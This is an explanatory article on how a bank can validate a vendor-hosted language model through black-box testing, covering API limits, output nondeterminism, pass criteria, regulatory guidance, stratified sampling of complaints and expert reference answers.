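# Validating a Vendor's Language Model by Testing Its Inputs and Outputs Against Known Answers

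## What a deployer can and cannot see of a vendor's language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. It can do a good deal of office work this way, such as answering questions, sorting documents and drafting letters. Few of the organisations that use such a model build their own. Most rent one from a vendor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which trains the model and runs it on its own machines. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own product or process and is responsible for the result, sends text to the vendor over the network and gets text back. It has to find out from outside whether the model does the job, by sending inputs whose right answers it already has and comparing those answers with the model's outputs. Gathering this evidence is called validation, and it ends in a decision to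 approve, restrict or reject the model for a stated use.

A hypothetical bank receives 50,000 customer complaints a month and wants an assistant that sorts each one into one of six categories (card payments, transfers, fees, loans, fraud, staff conduct) and drafts a reply from the bank's policy documents. Search software finds the relevant passages, a vendor's model does the reading and writing, filters check the inputs and outputs, and staff review the drafts before customers get them. Most mistakes are minor, such as sending a fee complaint to the loans team, which delays it by a day. But the bank has decided in advance that it is unacceptable to send a letter telling a customer she has no right to a refund when she has one, and much of its testing is meant to measure how often that happens.

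### The weights, and what crosses the network

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Computing the scores takes a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers the model multiplies by are called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion weights. Alibaba published them, so anyone with enough hardware can run and inspect the model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their flagship models. The bank instead gets an endpoint, which is a network address where the vendor serves a model under a given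 name.

The bank's policies are presumably not in the training data. Anthropic's *Glossary* distinguishes that data from the context window, the text a model can refer to while it writes, which Anthropic likens to a "working memory". Any information the model uses about this bank must therefore be in the call.

A call consists of a system prompt, the user input and some settings. The system prompt holds the deployer's standing instructions. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main ways of calling a model, now calls this a "developer message" and describes it as instructions the model should follow regardless of what the user sends. The bank's system prompt might list the six categories and forbid any promise of compensation. The user input is the complaint, along with the passages that document search found. The settings include the model's name, a cap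 on the length of the output and, if the bank wants one, a template that forces the category into a fixed format. The template guarantees that the answer is well formed but doesn't affect whether it is right.

A deployer receives the text of the reply and some data about it. Anthropic's *Create a Message* lists the name of the model that answered, the reason it stopped and a count of the tokens. The count matters because many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the vendor charges for that reasoning while withholding it. In Microsoft's sample reply for GPT-5, hosted on its Azure cloud, the model produced 2,919 tokens, of which 1,792 were reasoning that the customer never receives. On Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a deployer can't switch the reasoning off, and it comes back blank by default. Deployers can ask some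 models for a summary. The length cap covers reasoning and reply together, so a letter to a customer can break off in mid-sentence because hidden reasoning used up the allowance. The bank would learn the cause only from the stop reason and the count.

Sometimes the vendor also returns token probabilities, which show the most likely tokens at each position in the output and how likely each was. These help a tester because a category chosen at 51% deserves more suspicion than one chosen at 99%. OpenAI's reference page allows up to 20 tokens per position. However, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 vendors, returned probabilities. Anthropic's list of request settings has no such option. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop the request for probabilities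 whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always do. To get probabilities from this family, a bank has to use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off, which may not be the configuration it would prefer to use.

### Why the same complaint can get different replies

Send one complaint twice and the two drafts will probably differ. Part of this is deliberate. The software that picks each token doesn't always take the likeliest one; it draws at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has score z(i), then at temperature T its probability is

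P(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the favourite has a 67% chance. At T = 0.5 that rises to 87%, and at T = 2 it falls to 51%. The formula breaks down at T = 0, where it would divide by zero, so by convention the software simply takes the token with the highest score every time.

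Vendors disagree in their documentation on whether setting a model's temperature to 0 makes its output repeatable, as it should in principle. According to Cohere's help page *Temperature*, a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". Anthropic warned in an older edition of its reference that results even at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". OpenAI has deprecated its "seed" setting, which was meant to make draws repeatable but carried the caveat that "Determinism is not guaranteed".

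The evidence is against Cohere's claim as a general rule. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the American AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, describes a test in which the company's researchers gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

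The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of addition affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order changes with the size of the batch, which is the group of requests from many customers that a server handles together. The fastest order for a small batch isn't the fastest for a large one, so the software switches between them, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is at that moment. A popular explanation is that a graphics chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers differently each time, but when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip, the answers matched to the last bit.

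The token scores for the bank's complaint shift very slightly with other customers' traffic. This usually doesn't change the output. But when two tokens have nearly equal top scores, a tiny shift can swap them, and the rest of the letter may then change too because each later token depends on the earlier ones. Hardware differences add to the variation, since a vendor is likely to send successive requests to different chips, as Chauvin and colleagues point out. They sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, and the probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average the whole time.

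A vendor could remove the batch effect by using software that fixes the order of addition. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical texts this way, but in a speed test on a smaller model, its software took 42 seconds and the ordinary software took 26. The deployer can't impose this fix from outside, and on several recent models it can't set the temperature either. Anthropic rejects any request that changes the temperature from its default on Claude Opus 4.7 or a later model, and OpenAI has developers remove the settings for temperature and token probabilities when a GPT-6 model reasons. The deployer can set "effort", which is roughly how much reasoning the model does before it answers. It should set effort explicitly and record the setting, because the default is high on Claude Opus 5 and medium on Opus 5.5.

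A single correct reply is therefore one draw from a range of possible replies. Suppose every complaint had the same small chance of getting a wrong refund deadline as "New York City" had of appearing in the Feynman test. The bank would then write 400 letters a month with the wrong deadline, but a tester who ran any one complaint once would see nothing wrong 992 times in 1,000.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box evidence

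In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience of validating AI applications in financial institutions and sort evidence by how much of the process the tester can see.

Black-box evidence consists of the input and the final output. The bank sends in a complaint about a blocked card, gets back a category and a draft, and compares both with the answer its staff agreed on beforehand. Grey-box evidence adds part of what happened in between, such as the passages that document search supplied, or a token probability where the vendor gives one. For example, the draft might quote a refund deadline of 30 days when the right figure is 60. If the bank can see the passages, it can tell whether the search supplied last year's policy or the model misread the current one. These faults need different repairs, but the bank can't tell them apart from the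 final text alone.

Payzun and colleagues use "white-box evidence" to mean the full record of the assistant's steps, including every search query, every tool call and its inputs, and every retry. This record can expose problems even when the assistant's final letter is good. For instance, the bank might find that the assistant had been pasting customers' account numbers into search queries that were stored in a log. Elsewhere in AI research, "white-box" usually means access to the model's weights, which is much harder to get. The bank owns its document search and its logs, so it can have a record of nearly everything around the model, but it has no access to the weights.

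*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) draws the same boundary, defining a black-box system as one whose source code, weights and architecture are inaccessible. It represents such a system as a function, o = M(h), where h is the history of inputs and outputs so far and o is the next output. For a vendor's model, M(h) is best treated as a random draw, for the reasons above. People still disagree about whether deployers or their auditors should get more access than this.

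### Why the bank has to run its own tests

The customer uses a system that combines the vendor's model with the prompt, document search, filters, tools and human review. Payzun and colleagues stress that any component can spoil the output even when the model is strong, as the outdated policy did. Some of the components belong to the vendor. Microsoft's sample replies include the results of filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, applied to both input and output. A bank will receive complaints from people who say their debts have made them suicidal, and it needs to know whether the filters block them. When one of Anthropic's safety filters declines a request to Opus 5.5, the reply has the network code for success and the word "refusal" in the stop reason, so software that checks only for error codes would record the refusal as an answer.

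The vendor tests its model, and because it has the weights, it can run some tests that no customer could. Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, help a bank compare models before it picks one. But Payzun and colleagues argue that a model that does well on general financial questions may still fail on one bank's internal policies or local vocabulary, and they recommend that banks treat benchmarks as "sampling instruments". The vendor has not seen the bank's fee schedule and cannot know that the bank would rather misroute a hundred complaints than make one false statement about a refund. Alamdari and colleagues argue more generally that what counts as correct behaviour depends on the product, the sector and the country whose law applies.

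Air Canada was held liable in 2024 for false statements its chatbot made, and Alamdari and colleagues cite the case as a warning to companies that adopt these tools. One case doesn't settle the law everywhere, but a bank would be unwise to count on blaming its supplier, and bank supervisors increasingly expect validation of such systems. Payzun and colleagues list the usual obstacles to testing: few past cases to draw on, no agreement on what an acceptable answer is, the cost of expert labelling, and the distortions that made-up test cases introduce.

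The bank first writes down what the assistant must achieve and which errors would rule it out, before seeing any results. It then collects complaints, and staff decide the right category for each one and what the reply must and must not contain. The bank chooses a way to score free text, since a simple comparison won't work, and calculates how many cases it needs before a low error count is good evidence. It runs the cases, some of them several times, and tests the search, the filters and the human reviewers as well as the model. Based on the results, it approves the assistant, restricts it (to three of the six categories, say) or rejects it. If the assistant goes live, the bank reruns the same cases at intervals, because vendors change what runs behind an endpoint. It also replaces old cases as its policies and its customers' complaints change.

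## Setting the pass criteria before testing

Before the bank runs any complaints through the vendor's model, it needs claims that a count could prove false. No test can refute the claim that an assistant "handles complaints well", because the claim doesn't define bad handling. The bank therefore requires the assistant to choose the right category for at least 90% of complaints and to make a serious error, meaning a false statement of a customer's rights, in at most 0.5% of its replies. These thresholds mean little until the bank has decided what the assistant is for and exactly what it is counting.

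### Intended use, units and classes of error

The assistant is intended only for written complaints from personal customers, and staff review every draft. It doesn't set compensation, deal with business customers or answer lawyers' letters. The bank writes these exclusions down because excluded questions will arrive anyway. A customer complaining about a loan fee may ask in the same message whether she should consolidate her debts. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) treats advice outside a product's declared scope as a failure even when the advice is correct, because giving it may breach professional or regulatory limits. With the exclusion in writing, the bank can mark a sound paragraph on debt consolidation as an error. Without it, one scorer might reward the paragraph and another penalise it.

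The unit of analysis is the thing the bank counts. If each reply makes ten factual statements and one reply in 200 contains a single false statement, the error rate is 0.5% of replies but only 0.05% of statements. A project team that wanted a flattering number could truthfully report the smaller one. The bank counts replies because one false statement about a refund can mislead a customer even if the other nine are correct. It counts errors in the assistant's drafts before staff review them, because it wants to measure separately how many errors reviewers catch.

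The pass criteria also need a rule for refusals, because an assistant that declined to answer half of all complaints would make very few false statements and easily meet the 0.5% limit. The bank therefore counts a declined complaint as wrongly sorted, so a model that refuses more than one complaint in ten fails.

The bank can start from a checklist to avoid overlooking whole kinds of failure. Zhou's checklist has six categories: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, breaches of privacy and security, bias, instability when something changes, and misuse by people who write inputs to trick the model. These categories sort errors by kind, but the bank has to rank errors by harm to set pass criteria. A wrong branch opening time and a wrong refund deadline are both factual errors, but only the wrong deadline can cost a customer money.

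The bank treats false statements of rights as the most serious errors, with the 0.5% limit. Wrong categories come next, with a limit of 10%. Clumsy wording is the least serious; staff fix it in review, and the bank records it without setting a pass mark. The bank needs to decide borderline cases before testing, while nobody has a result to defend. For example, it counts telling a customer that a decision is final when she can still appeal as a serious error. Failing to mention the appeal is a lesser error, which reviewers must correct. Privacy leaks and attempts to trick the model would rarely appear in a sample of ordinary complaints, so the bank tests for them separately.

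### Why 90% and 0.5%

The bank can work out its limits from what errors cost and how well its staff do now. Suppose a misrouted complaint costs $5 in staff time, and a false statement of rights costs $500 in compensation and rework. That fits the bank's view that one false statement is as bad as a hundred misrouted complaints. Suppose also that an audit of last year's complaints found that staff misrouted 8% of them and misstated customers' rights in 1% of letters. At 50,000 complaints a month, the comparison is:

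| Error | Staff today | Assistant exactly at its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | 8%: 4,000 a month, $20,000 | 10%: 5,000 a month, $25,000 |
| False statement of rights | 1%: 500 a month, $250,000 | 0.5%: 250 a month, $125,000 |
| Total cost of errors | $270,000 | $150,000 |

An assistant that only just passed would sort slightly worse than the staff do, but its errors would cost 44% less. That figure doesn't include the hours it would save or account for the errors reviewers would catch.

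On the same figures, if the assistant misroutes a share *w* of complaints and makes a serious error in a share *s* of replies, its errors cost 5*w* + 500*s* dollars per complaint. The staff's errors cost 5 × 0.08 + 500 × 0.01 = $5.40 per complaint. With *w* at 10%, the assistant breaks even with the staff when *s* is (5.40 − 0.50) / 500, or 0.98%.

The bank sets its limit at about half of that, for two reasons. First, the $500 includes only what the bank pays. A customer who believes a false letter and gives up her refund doesn't complain again, and her loss doesn't appear in the bank's accounts. Second, software errors tend to cluster. An assistant working from an outdated policy can repeat the same false deadline in every letter on the subject until somebody notices, while a tired employee gets one letter wrong.

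Separate limits are needed because a limit on total cost alone would allow an absurd result. With serious errors at 0.5%, the assistant could misroute 29,000 of the 50,000 complaints and still cost no more than the staff. The $5 figure is based on an occasional misrouted letter being easy to pass on, and it would not hold for 29,000 of them.

An overall figure can also hide a failure in one category. If fraud makes up 4% of complaints, an assistant that never recognised fraud could still sort 96% correctly. The bank checks each category as well as the total, and holds back any category in which the assistant does worse than the staff. For fraud, the bank cares more about recall (the share of real fraud complaints that the assistant finds) than about precision (the share of its "fraud" labels that are right), because missing a fraud complaint is worse than sending a few extra letters to the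 fraud team.

Human performance limits how high the bank can reasonably set the pass mark. Some complaints belong in two categories at once, such as a fee charged on a fraudulent transfer, and experienced staff will disagree about them. If two of them agree on 93% of complaints, a 99% pass mark would require the assistant to match the reference answers more often than the experts match each other. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide written for outside evaluators by a group of ten governments' AI bodies, recommends using human baselines to ground such decisions. It adds that the baselines must also be statistically sound, so an audit of forty letters would not be enough.

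The bank also needs to compare the model with its old software, which sorts complaints by keyword, and with a rival vendor's model. If the old software already sorts 88% of complaints correctly, a costly model at 90% is a poor bargain for sorting alone. For comparisons between models, the International Network wants the scoring to stay identical but allows the prompts to differ, because a prompt that suits one model may work poorly with another. The bank can therefore tune a prompt to each model, provided that the same people score all the replies by the same rules.

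### Fixing the decision in advance

The bank then writes down what it will do with each possible result. If the assistant meets both limits, the bank approves it. If it sorts well but makes too many serious errors in its letters, the assistant sorts and staff keep writing the letters. If its letters are safe but its sorting falls short, staff sort and the assistant drafts the letters. If it misses both limits, the bank rejects it. The assistant meets a limit only if the bank has tested enough cases to rule out luck. An inconclusive result counts as a miss until further testing settles it.

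Without such a rule, somebody may see a score of 88% six months into the project and point out that a dozen of the failed complaints were ambiguous. They may be right, but nobody checks the complaints the assistant passed for ambiguity, so these corrections can only raise the score. If the bank really has set a bad criterion, it can change it, but it should record the change and test again on complaints that nobody has used yet.

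If the assistant fails overall but does well on card payments and transfers, the bank might approve it for those two categories only. With six categories, however, one or two can look good by chance, so the bank should confirm both results on fresh complaints before relying on them.

The people who built the assistant shouldn't be the only ones to sign off the criteria. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism from people who have the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. When a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance recommends controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A bank could treat conditional approval the same way, with the limits and an end date written into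 the decision.

### Whether the test measures what the bank cares about

An assistant can meet every limit on a test that measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure, and external validity is the degree to which its results hold in real conditions. The bank wants to know whether customers get correct letters from the right team, but it can only check whether a label matches the one its staff chose and whether a draft contains a statement its policy experts consider false. Any difference between these checks and what the bank wants to know can make a high score misleading.

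If the bank scored drafts by how closely they resembled letters that staff had written, it would be measuring style, and a draft that copied the house style but changed "60 days" to "30 days" would score almost perfectly. If the test complaints all came from the bank's web form, where customers pick a subject and write two tidy sentences, the results would be weak evidence of how the model handles a four-page letter that mentions a blocked card on page three.

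The International Network asks evaluators to start by defining precisely what they are measuring, to state what the definition leaves out, and to measure any components separately. For the bank, that rules out a single "quality score" that combines sorting with drafting, since strong sorting could offset misleading letters. In the same guide, the Network warns that evaluators who decide to automate scoring tend to drift towards whatever a machine can score easily. A program can check a category in a millisecond, whereas judging a statement about refund rights takes an expert or a carefully tested LLM judge. The bank will therefore have far more data on the 90% than on the 0.5%, and it will be tempted to report those data first.

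### Public benchmarks and vendor claims

A bank has reason to run its own tests even when a vendor's model leads the public benchmarks. Payzun and colleagues, of the financial consultancy Prometeia, write that even finance benchmarks reduce financial work to fixed questions with simplified standards for an acceptable answer. They mention FinanceBench, in which a model answers questions about company filings that it can consult. A model can be very good at finding a figure in an annual report and still tell a customer that she has missed a deadline that has not passed.

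A score also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Payzun and colleagues point out that a newer model may score higher but refuse different requests, cite sources differently or respond differently to the same prompt. The bank's letters could therefore get worse after it switches to a higher-scoring model.

The vendor also chose the benchmark, prompt and settings behind its claims, usually to measure the model's best performance. That is legitimate, but the bank needs to know how the model performs in everyday use with the bank's own prompt and search software. The vendor's documents are still useful for other questions, such as which languages the model handles and what its known limits are.

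Payzun and colleagues propose five areas of evidence instead of a single score. Data covers whether the bank's test complaints and the policy documents that the search software reads are current, free of duplicates and typical of the real work. Model design covers whether the choice of model, search method and prompt suits the task, and they note that a smaller model may be enough for simple sorting. Performance covers the bank's two limits, results by category and the worst individual failures. Model use and governance covers who is responsible for the assistant, when staff must step in and which changes trigger new tests. IT architecture and implementation includes response times under heavy load and what happens when the vendor's service is down.

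They treat the five areas as independent, so the bank should not approve an assistant just because it meets the two limits. Both limits are necessary for approval, but a serious problem in any of the other four areas can still block it. For example, an assistant could meet both limits in testing and still be unfit for use because it stalls on the first working day of the month, when complaints pile up.

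The paper argues a position and reports no measurements, so a bank can't learn from it how often a model with a top benchmark score fails in a real application, or how much worse a mediocre scorer would do. Its authors also do this kind of validation for a living. Still, the central point, that a public benchmark can't test the bank's own policies, doesn't depend on data.

Payzun and colleagues accept drawing up a shortlist as a proper use of public benchmarks, and it saves many hours of expert time. If an expert needs five minutes to score a draft, 1,000 drafts take about 83 hours, so testing twenty models would take almost 1,700 hours and testing three would take 250. A bank can reasonably drop the models that do badly on benchmarks for following instructions or answering from long documents, and have its experts test the rest.

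It should look at the benchmark first, though. The International Network advises evaluators to read some of the questions and check whether the benchmark is "saturated", meaning that the leading models all score too high for it to distinguish them. The questions may also have been in the models' training data, which inflates their scores. A one-point gap between two leaders on an old public test is no reason to prefer either, but a thirty-point gap is probably a reason to prefer the higher scorer.

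### What authorities ask for

In April 2026 the three main US federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with a new text, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but says the principles "remain applicable" to vendor models. These principles include validating the vendor's product, either in-house or through an outside party. The regulators also expect the bank to keep checking whether the product is accurate and still fit for its purpose. They refer to the bank's own "established performance thresholds" and don't set a pass mark, so the bank has to choose its numbers and defend them.

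A footnote then excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The complaints assistant is generative AI, so SR 26-2 doesn't cover it. The bank still can't simply skip validation, because under the same footnote it should use its own risk management to determine what controls such tools need. The guidance isn't enforceable even where it applies, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The bank can sensibly use the guidance's method for the assistant, but it can't claim that doing so satisfies a rule.

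The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned, and it does not seem to have appeared since.

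The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on November 4, gives its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of super intelligence, the US government's new term for artificial intelligence in general. It suggests classifying each use by the consequences of failure and the degree of human oversight, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. By that reasoning, the complaints assistant would move into a higher class if the bank stopped reviewing its letters, even though the model stayed the same.

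The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that the OCC's framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. But the framework suggests what an examiner may ask to see. According to the firm's summary, a bank may document before launch what a system is for, what it is not for and when a person must step in. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, which roughly correspond to the bank's 90% and 0.5% figures. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that their umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

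The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and a company's duties under it depend on what it uses a system for. Payzun and colleagues note that a policy search tool and a system that helps to assess creditworthiness may carry different obligations even if both run on the same model. A bank therefore has to decide on the intended use before it can know its legal duties. They also report that a provisional agreement of May 2026 set later dates for certain duties on high-risk systems. The EU also has a code of practice that requires evaluations to show external validity and reproducibility, but it is meant for companies that build general-purpose models, and a bank that rents one can't rely on it as evidence about its own application.

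Official advice on how to run the tests is voluntary and still being developed. The US standards agency, NIST, published a draft called NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. The notice announcing it, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists deployers among the intended readers. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. Comments closed on March 31, and NIST's AI centre had not listed a final version among its updates by early December. The International Network, whose members include Britain, Canada, Singapore and the EU, based its own guide on the draft. That guide leaves out how to construct a test and how to interpret the results, the parts that a deployer with its own complaints and policies needs most.

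In comments on the NIST draft, researchers at Princeton objected that it concentrates on what models can do. They argued that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" as an objective and that reliability should be a separate one. The bank could therefore add a criterion for how often the assistant puts the same complaint in the same category when given it five times. An assistant that always gets the same hard 10% of complaints wrong is easier to manage than one that gets a different 10% wrong each day, because the bank can learn to send the hard complaints straight to staff.

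## Building the test set and its reference answers

To check the assistant against its two limits, the bank needs a test set of complaints, each with a reference answer that gives the right category and lists what a reply must and must not contain. The bank can take the complaints from last year's mail, but it has to write most of the answers itself.

### Sampling real complaints

The bank draws complaints at random from a full year of traffic, because a single month would miss seasonal problems. It includes complaints from the web form, email and scanned letters, and leaves their spelling mistakes in. The International Network recommends test conditions as close to real use as is practical, so the bank also sends each complaint to the model inside the prompt planned for production.

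A simple random sample would contain too few of the complaints that matter most. If fraud makes up 4% of traffic, 500 random complaints would include about 20 fraud cases. The bank therefore divides the traffic into groups and draws a fixed number of complaints from each. It doesn't yet know the true categories, so it uses the ones staff chose at the time. Some of those choices were wrong, but the errors don't bias the results as long as each complaint keeps the weight of the group it came from.

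The weights are needed because over-sampling rare groups distorts the overall score. If group *k* makes up a share W(k) of real traffic, and the assistant gets a share a(k) of that group's test complaints right, its estimated accuracy on real traffic is

A = Σₖ W(k) × a(k)

Suppose the bank tests 200 complaints from each group:

| Category staff chose | Share of traffic | Correct out of 200 | Contribution to A |
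|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 35% | 190 (95%) | 33.25% |
| Transfers | 25% | 186 (93%) | 23.25% |
| Fees | 20% | 184 (92%) | 18.40% |
| Loans | 12% | 180 (90%) | 10.80% |
| Fraud | 4% | 140 (70%) | 2.80% |
| Staff conduct | 4% | 164 (82%) | 3.28% |
| All | 100% | 1,044 of 1,200 (87%) | 91.78% |

The unweighted score of 87% would fall below the bank's 90% limit, while the weighted score is above it. The bank would still have to check the 70% score for fraud separately, since it holds back any category in which the assistant does worse than staff. Staff will also have misfiled some real fraud complaints in the card payments group, so to calculate recall for fraud, the bank counts every complaint that its experts label as fraud and weights each one by W(k)/n(k), where n(k) is the number of test complaints from that complaint's group.

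The bank can over-sample cases where errors do the most harm in the same way. Suppose 15% of complaints raise a question about the customer's rights, and the bank tests 500 of those and 500 others. It finds 10 serious errors in the rights group (2%) and one among the others (0.2%). The raw rate is 1.1%, more than twice the limit, but the weighted rate is 0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 0.2% = 0.47%, just under it. One more error among the ordinary complaints would raise the weighted rate to 0.64%. Over-sampling lets the bank estimate the rights group's error rate more precisely, but each ordinary complaint then affects the weighted rate much more than each rights complaint does, so the bank can't test only a handful of ordinary ones.

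### Personal data and complaints nobody has sent yet

The bank will send these complaints to a vendor repeatedly and show them to several experts, so it first removes the personal data. It should replace names and account numbers with invented ones rather than black them out, because the assistant won't receive redacted letters in use. It should move all the dates in a case by the same number of days, since a refund deadline depends on the interval between them. Some details identify people without naming them, such as being the only dentist in a small village, and software that searches for names won't catch these. Payzun and colleagues warn that altering test data can distort its meaning, so someone has to reread each altered complaint and confirm that the right answer is still the same.

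Past traffic contains nothing about a refund rule that takes effect next month, and perhaps nothing about a day-long payments outage. Experienced complaints staff write test cases for these situations by hand. The bank doesn't know how often such complaints will arrive, so it has no W(k) for them and reports their results separately from the weighted score.

### Can a model write the test complaints?

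Complaints written by a language model would probably be too clear, although the model could read the policy documents and write thousands of them, with answers, in an afternoon. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared human and synthetic questions for systems that search documents before answering. In three of its four datasets, the synthetic questions were generally more specific and technical, while real users' questions were often general or vague. For example, a synthetic complaint might name the fee and the date it was charged, while a real customer might write "you've done it again".

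Synthetic items can also favour some systems over others. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that synthetic test collections for search often overrated systems built on language models, especially when a model had also supplied the labels. GPT-4 scored results more generously than human judges did and favoured systems and queries similar to its own output. Newer models may behave differently, but a bank choosing between two vendors still shouldn't use one vendor's model to write the test questions.

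The bank can check how well synthetic complaints work in its own case. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) describes a method: run several models on both human and synthetic questions, then compare their accuracies with a Pearson correlation and their rankings with a Spearman correlation. For *n* models without ties, the Spearman correlation is

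ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models score 91%, 88%, 84% and 80% on real complaints and 97%, 98%, 95% and 93% on synthetic ones. The top two have swapped places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The ranking is nearly right, but all four models pass a 90% limit that only one of them really meets.

The bank approves or rejects an assistant based on its level of accuracy, so even a perfect ranking wouldn't be enough. Synthetic complaints are useful for weeding out bad prompts early and for trying many wordings of the same problem. The bank should label them as synthetic and exclude them from the score it uses to make its decision.

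### How experts write the reference answers

The bank needs new labels for its old complaints because staff, who chose the existing ones, misrouted 8% of complaints last year. An assistant that sorted every complaint perfectly would score only 92% against the existing labels.

Labeling starts with written instructions that define each category and settle the known borderline cases. For example, a complaint about a fee charged on a fraudulent transfer goes to the fraud team. Two experts try the instructions on about fifty complaints, and the bank rewrites any instructions they interpret differently. Two experts then label each complaint without seeing each other's answers, the original staff label or any model's output. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a similar audit of 400 test items. Three reviewers judged each item alone, without seeing the reference answers or the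 models' judgments. They then settled their disagreements by going back to the text and the instructions, and recorded their reasons.

If the bank has more than two experts, it should vary how they are paired. For an audit of 150 items, *MisleadQA* (2026) used six annotators and assigned exactly ten items to each possible pair. An expert who has misunderstood the instructions will then disagree with every partner, which makes the problem easy to trace.

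A senior colleague resolves the disagreements. Sometimes both answers are acceptable, and the reference answer should allow both. In other cases the policy documents don't settle the customer's question, and the correct response is to pass it to staff. The bank labels these complaints "unanswerable" and keeps them in the test. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) also recommends keeping impossible questions in a medical benchmark, changing their answers to "N/A" so that a model gets credit for abstaining, and mentioning in the prompt that abstaining is sometimes right. The bank still counts a refusal as an error on all the other complaints.

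"Unanswerable" should be the reference answer only when the experts agree that the policy doesn't address the complaint. If they still disagree about what the policy means, the complaint has no reference answer, and the bank should set it aside and leave it out of the score. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this when checking Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. It put 689 questions in a separate "uncertain" set and noted why each one was uncertain and what expertise would resolve it.

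For the letters, the experts list required and forbidden content rather than use a model answer written by staff, since a good letter can take many forms. Suppose a customer reports a card payment from 45 days ago that she didn't make, and the policy allows claims for 60 days. The reply must tell her that she can still claim, how to do it, and by what date. It must not tell her that she is too late or promise her a particular sum. The list doesn't prescribe tone or order. Each entry cites the policy clause and its date. The experts write the list before they read any of the assistant's drafts, because a fluent draft could influence them.

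The wording of these lists affects which answers fail. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested assistants on questions about the EU's AI Act, using expert lists that averaged 1.8 criteria for easy questions and 3.7 for hard ones. Some of the most frequent failures came from criteria that required a clear "no" where the assistants had answered "not necessarily". The bank will have the same problem. If a draft tells a customer who is entitled to a refund that she "may not be" entitled, the experts need to have decided beforehand whether that counts as a false statement of her rights. It probably should, since she may well give up.

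### Cohen's kappa

Before adjudication, the bank measures how often the two experts agreed. Simple percentages can be misleading here, because two people who both answer "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each expert answered at random but kept their usual proportion of each answer. Kappa is 1 if the experts always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

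Suppose two experts read 200 complaints and decide whether the policy documents answer each one. Both say yes on 150 and both say no on 30. They disagree on the other 20, and each expert says yes on ten of those. Observed agreement is 180/200, or 90%. Each expert said yes 160 times (80%) and no 40 times (20%), so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22/0.32, or 0.69.

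Kappa has no universal pass mark, and the bank will learn more from reading the 20 disagreements than from the score. If most of them concern one badly drafted clause, the bank can clarify the instructions and have the experts label those complaints again.

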